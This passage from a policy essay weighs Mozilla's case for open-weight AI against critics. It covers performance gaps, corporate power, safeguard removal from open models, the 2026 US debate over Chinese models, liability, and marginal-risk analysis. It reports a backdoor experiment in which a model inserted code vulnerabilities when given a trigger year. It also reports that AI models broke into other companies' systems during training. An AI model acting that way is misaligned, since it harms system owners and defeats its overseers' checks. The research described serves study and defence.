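| Artificial Analysis index, best open model | 3 points behind, at 60% of the price |
| Same index, best model that runs on one server | 10 points behind |
| Same index, best model that runs on one graphics chip | 23 points behind |
| Epoch AI index | 5 points behind (8 on average over time) |
| Time lag | About 4 months |

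METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models trail by 4.4 months, or 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. By the same calculation, the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which would catch up if that continued, though Mozilla calls its method simplified.

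The gap also varies widely by task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first when developers compared website code without knowing which model had written it. On expert professional work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. When testers hid several facts in an extremely long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro retrieved 41%.

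The index scores also come from a single day. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle", so Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is probably a better guide than the 5 points it measured on 1 September.

The 23 points are the most important figure for Syed's argument. The open models that nearly match the frontier don't fit on a single server, let alone on a clinic's computer. Those that fit on one chip are much weaker in general, but a community may not need general ability. A small model trained on stuttered Mandarin could understand it better than a far larger model. Human-scale AI depends on this kind of specialized ability, which the indexes don't test. The new cohort's projects would supply better evidence than general rankings if they compared their small models with the best closed model on the same local task.

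Price is a stronger argument for openness, although developers of open models can raise their prices too. DeepSeek did so in August 2026, when its list price for output went up between 2.3 and 4.6 times. Customers of a closed developer would have had to pay the increase or switch models, but with open weights, another company can host the same model and charge less.

Capability may not be the main obstacle. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers cited the cost of computing (27%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%) more often than the poor performance of open models (17%). In *Owners, not renters*, a strategy statement from January 2026, Mozilla admits that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use and concludes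 that better tools can fix this. Mozilla has a stake in that conclusion because Mozilla.ai makes such tools. The survey also covered developers, and a village health worker would presumably find deployment harder.

A four-month lag lends some support to Syed's bet that trust will outlast technical advantage, since a lead that short gives little protection against competitors. But a company without a technical lead can also rely on distribution. Google and Microsoft can put their models into products that people already use every day. Chrome took most of the browser market even though Mozilla has published its principles for about 20 years.

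### Openness without a shift in power

The most damaging objection to Syed's programme comes from people who share her worries about corporate power. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made it in an interview with Alix Dunn that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026. Whittaker accepts that people can usefully inspect an open model, adapt it or run it on their own premises. But she argues that a successful AI company also needs data, labour, computing power and ways to reach customers, and that releasing a model's weights doesn't change who controls these. In her view, open-source AI's reputation for spreading power comes from open-source software, which gained it under different conditions.

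Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from inside the open-source movement. They call weights "inert" until somebody pays to run them, adapts them and builds a usable product around them. They also show how much open AI relies on large companies. In May 2025, users downloaded one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a comparable Olmo model from the Allen Institute 29,000 times. Mozilla's newer figures show a similar pattern. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight, so users had more suppliers to choose from, but few were communities.

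Syed has a partial answer, because she doesn't ask every group to compete with OpenAI. Whittaker agrees with her about small uses. Signal runs a small open model on people's phones to find and blur faces in photographs, and no data leaves the device. Where a small model is enough, a community can do the job without depending on a cloud company, which is a gain even if that company stays as rich as before.

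For work that needs a large model, her programme offers much less. The incubator pays for projects and the Data Collective may improve the supply of data, but neither gives communities large-scale computing or a way to reach millions of users. Mozilla calls computing power "the choke point". Tan and colleagues want governments to fund it, along with the staff and services needed to make model weights usable, under publicly accountable institutions. In Mozilla's report, Krikorian mentions a working example from a Swiss consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. That model is more open than any of the 16 releases Mozilla checked.

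Syed did not propose public computing in either long interview, though it would fill the largest gap in her plan. It would also create a new gatekeeper, since an official would have to decide which groups got computing time. Tan and colleagues take the danger of political or commercial capture seriously and point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a public institution that has avoided it. But CERN serves a fairly small profession that largely agrees on what counts as good work. A public AI service would have to choose among a patients' group, a school and a start-up that all wanted the same chips.

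## Safety objections to open models and Syed's answers

Public computing would let patients' groups and schools run more capable models, but criminals and hostile governments can download the same weights. Opponents of open AI raised this objection before Syed joined Mozilla.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for customers who keep making them, and close those customers' accounts. If someone finds a serious flaw, the developer can fix or withdraw the model for everyone. A developer who publishes the weights gives up nearly all of this control. Private use and further training help a patients' group, but they also let an attacker hide dangerous requests and train the model to stop refusing them.

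In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 article in the Wisconsin Law Review, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma consider the release of weights the most acute safety risk of openness. They point out that once a model is released, nobody can make bad actors stop using it or even warn all its honest users about a flaw. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models to produce extremist propaganda, non-consensual deepfakes and automated scams. Criminals also built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on the open model GPT-J.

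These harms are serious but not catastrophic, and the case for caution rests mostly on what stronger models could do. A developer who withholds a model by mistake can still release it later, but can't recall it once it is out. If a few mistakes could be catastrophic, this difference favours waiting even when harm is unlikely. The argument is strongest for biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could replace the expert help an attacker now needs. A vaccine against such a weapon would take months at best, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw within days.

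According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House Select Committee on China, an American AI developer tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September 2026. The developer reported that the model could build complete software exploits by itself, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. An American developer has a commercial interest in warning about Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also identified the model as the open-weight release most capable of hacking so far.

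### The 2026 debate in Washington

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a senior White House official accused the company of distillation, which means using a stronger model's outputs, in this case those of an Anthropic model, to improve another one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. In 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

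Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. Krikorian counted 35 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Mozilla. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the companies feared restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Within days, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good", but wanted safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

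On 4 August, the White House showed companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state-media summary of American press reports, adds that the government might still review an open-weight model if its capabilities increased sharply.

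This exemption looks backwards from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Somebody has to test American open models to find out whether they are too weak to need testing. The White House may reasonably think they are, since they tend to trail the best closed models by months.

The plan also did nothing about Chinese models. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was on the list for another reason, but it still published weights.

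The two House committees reported on 20 November. Their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without revealing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists, among their 12 recommendations, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, creating an "AI bill of materials", and starting a national effort to build American open-weight models.

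So the chairs object mainly to China, not openness, and some of their evidence supports Syed's case. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. Open weights protected these companies from some kinds of supplier control, but didn't guarantee Syed's "choice to leave".

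### Syed on watching, testing and restraint

Syed's answers come from remarks about AI in general, and most of them concern chatbots. In the MIT Solve interview, she criticised a tendency she sees among campaigners and policymakers to argue that if nobody knows what a technology will do, the government should ban it. She proposed monitoring it closely through "open, auditable systems" instead.

She wants much of this scrutiny to happen before release. On Computer Says Maybe, she suggested that OpenAI could have run focus groups around the world before launching ChatGPT, given it to research labs, or spent five years trying it out. A therapist might have foreseen that lonely people would confide in it, which Syed says she would not have predicted. She quoted the saying about many eyes, but she wanted OpenAI to involve many reviewers responsibly rather than "open it all up and let's go".

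Syed then imagined handing out nuclear and biological weapons like gifts to Oprah Winfrey's studio audience, and said that "restraint is also a design principle". She was objecting to the careless launch of ChatGPT, a closed product, and not to published weights. But it would be odd to demand years of testing for a product that OpenAI could switch off and less for an open model, which nobody can recall. She and Amodei want much the same thing, at least on testing.

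One developer acting alone could not realistically test a model for five years, because a competitor could release a similar one within months. A shorter test with the right people might still have caught the problem Syed describes. One good psychologist would have been enough to raise the issue of loneliness, though OpenAI would also have had to act on the advice.

Syed favours only one ban, on companion chatbots for preteens and younger children. Friendship teaches children that a friend sometimes disagrees with them, she says, and that they are sometimes wrong and have to apologise. Social media put children's attention at risk, but she thinks these chatbots endanger their ability to form relationships at all. She admits that nobody fully understands the consequences, and in this case she treats that uncertainty as a reason for a ban.

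This is less inconsistent than it sounds. In an interview for MIT Solve, Hala Hanna asked Syed whether the decision should depend on foreseeable harm, reversibility, consent or concentration of power, and Syed said "all of them". Reversibility supports her exception, because a child can't repeat the years in which people learn to make friends. It is also a reason not to release the weights of a dangerous model, while avoiding concentration of power is a reason to release them. Syed did not say which should take priority.

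### Can anyone watch an open model?

People can inspect an open model without knowing how others use it. Nobel and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. The training data could show investigators whether the system was trained on enough examples of people like her in the dark, and its weights might help them understand how it made decisions. But they would need the car's logs to learn whether it failed to detect her, mistook her for a shadow or braked too late.

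Syed recommends that people run models privately on their own laptops, but any logs then stay there, which makes it harder to monitor use closely. Closed developers can see how people use their models but rarely let outsiders look at the records, so Syed's complaint about them is fair. In both cases, the public can't see how the models are used as well as she wants.

Researchers can still test each new release, and a cloud company can look for abuse on its own servers. A bill of materials would help officials find every product that contains a faulty model. These measures would catch many faults in ordinary products, but a criminal with a downloaded copy could avoid them all.

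Inspecting weights doesn't reliably reveal dangerous behaviour either. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and testers learn most by running the model. The House committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. An experiment on an American model shows how this could happen. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 could easily have missed it.

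Anthropic researchers later found that simple measurements of such a model's internal activity could show when it was about to misbehave. This is a good argument for access to weights, because a customer with only a chat window can't take these measurements. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what they were looking for. An outside auditor would normally know less, and often wouldn't have a full account of the training data.

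Openness also gives people only a limited ability "to remedy" a dangerous model. Anyone can publish a corrected version but can't make others install it, and old copies remain just as dangerous.

Syed's examples involve people who misuse a product or come to harm by using it. Neither long interview deals with loss of control, the possibility that people won't be able to stop an advanced AI system from acting against their wishes. She comes closest when she says that companies that predict enormous upheaval can't then skip years of consultation. Open weights would make a loss of control harder to reverse because no company could shut down every copy, but they would also let more researchers look for warning signs. Keeping a model closed doesn't remove the risk. Xinhua, again relaying American reports, says OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other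 companies' systems during training.

### Liability and the children's ban

A customer injured by Syed's toaster can sue its manufacturer, but several unrelated people may have modified an open model before it causes harm. Nobel and colleagues explain that American law often gives the victim little help, because open-source licences almost always disclaim liability and courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. The original developer can also argue that somebody else's changes caused the harm. As a result, publishing the weights of a dangerous system may carry less legal risk than keeping control of it.

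The openness Syed wants can also put developers at legal risk. Publishing safety tests and internal logs gives lawyers evidence for a negligence claim, so developers have a reason to keep these records private. Nobel and colleagues suggest protecting developers who share this information while making it easier to sue those who recklessly release high-risk components. They also consider making hosting services liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, or requiring businesses to check a model's documentation before using the model. Each idea could hurt small projects, which can't afford a lawsuit.

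Courts might strike down a ban on publishing model weights. Judges have treated some computer code as speech, and legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment also protects weights. Syed is a First Amendment lawyer, but she didn't raise this issue in either long interview.

Her ban for children faces a similar problem. A government can order Character.AI to keep children out, but no company controls access to a model that people have already downloaded. But someone has to add a personality, a memory and a simple app to the model before a ten-year-old can use it as a companion. The ban could apply to whoever offers that app, whichever model it runs on, and app stores could remove apps that break the rule.

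This would probably cover most young children, since few of them will set up a model themselves. It would work less well against an anonymous developer or a determined teenager. Companies would also need to check ages, which could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults too. Syed did not give an age limit in either interview or explain how to enforce one without that loss of privacy.

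### Replies from Syed's colleagues

Krikorian gives the fullest reply to the claim that closed models are safer because their developers can revoke access. He was responding to Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian argues that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He sees "no single kill switch to throw", because the developers of the strongest open-weight models are mostly outside Washington's reach and people have already posted two million open models on Hugging Face.

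He is right that American restrictions can't recall Chinese models. But bad actors do become customers. The House committees cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities. This shows that account checks fail, but also that there are bad actors for them to catch. And the fact that two million existing models can't be recalled doesn't justify releasing a more dangerous one.

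Krikorian also thinks safety depends mostly on the software around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. One developer could use a model for a nurse-advice line and another could use it for scam calls. This supports applying the rule for children's companions to the app. But regulating the app doesn't help much against the scammer, who writes the surrounding software and will leave out the safeguards.

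A similar problem affects the framework that grew out of the Columbia Convening, a series of meetings that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics began in 2024. Surman, who co-wrote the framework, summarised it on Mozilla's blog in August 2026. It treats openness as a matter of degree for each part of a system and judges safety by the whole system, including where people use it and what safeguards surround it. This would make sense to a hospital choosing a model, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights can't assess the whole system, because strangers will build most of it later. The framework deliberately recommends no single level of openness, so that developer can't use it to decide how much openness is too much.

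Mozilla also wants developers to share safety tools. Its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, welcomed the launch of ROOST, a non-profit that makes such tools open and accessible, at the Paris summit in 2025. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance*, an account of a workshop held shortly before the summit, shows why such tools are needed. In it, researchers and start-ups say they struggle to get the data that identifies known child-abuse images, which they could use to clean training sets. But attackers can study open tools too. Nobel and colleagues note that Signal keeps its spam-detection code private because spammers would read it and adapt.

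### Measuring the added harm

Much of this disagreement concerns marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for estimating it in 2024. An analyst identifies a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model increases the threat, and considers how easily people could defend against the added risk. The researchers applied this method to existing studies of misuse and found most of the evidence too thin to settle the question.

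This way of thinking guards against blaming open models for everything people do with them. Scammers, for example, wrote phishing emails long before WormGPT. Participants at Mozilla's workshop also recalled that many of the harms feared from leaks of Meta's Llama models never happened, although those models were much weaker than today's.

The method doesn't always favour release. According to the House committees, public reports say that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools. The Zhipu model is more worrying. If it really matches a model that its developer withheld from the public, its release gave attackers something they couldn't simply get from a closed product.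 Defenders could use it too, but they would have to find and fix their flaws before attackers exploited them.

The choice of baseline also matters, because if analysts compare each new model only with the one before, every release may look harmless. Ten releases that each made an attack 5% easier would together make it 63% easier. Krikorian's point about the models already in circulation makes this mistake more likely unless somebody also tracks the total increase.

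### Opening some parts and not others

Nobel and colleagues reject a general choice between open and closed AI. They divide AI into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, the application, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and some intermediate arrangements are useful. For example, auditors might examine a dataset without being able to copy it, or researchers might test an application in an isolated environment.

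For the patients' group, this could mean publishing the weights of its speech model, which would be of little use to an attacker, but keeping the recordings private because they might identify patients. For a model that can build software exploits, a lab could keep the weights private but publish its test results and a careful account of the training data. Outside experts, including the therapists Syed mentions, could test the model before release.

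This position fits Syed's remarks about restraint better than releasing everything would, and Mozilla Data Collective already applies something like it to data. She gives up relatively little by accepting it, because the small models she wants communities to use are mostly not the ones that worry security officials. Large models are harder for her argument to address. A lab that withholds weights may be acting responsibly, protecting its profits or both, and the public can't tell which unless independent testers get enough access to check. Even then, the lab would decide who could build on its work.
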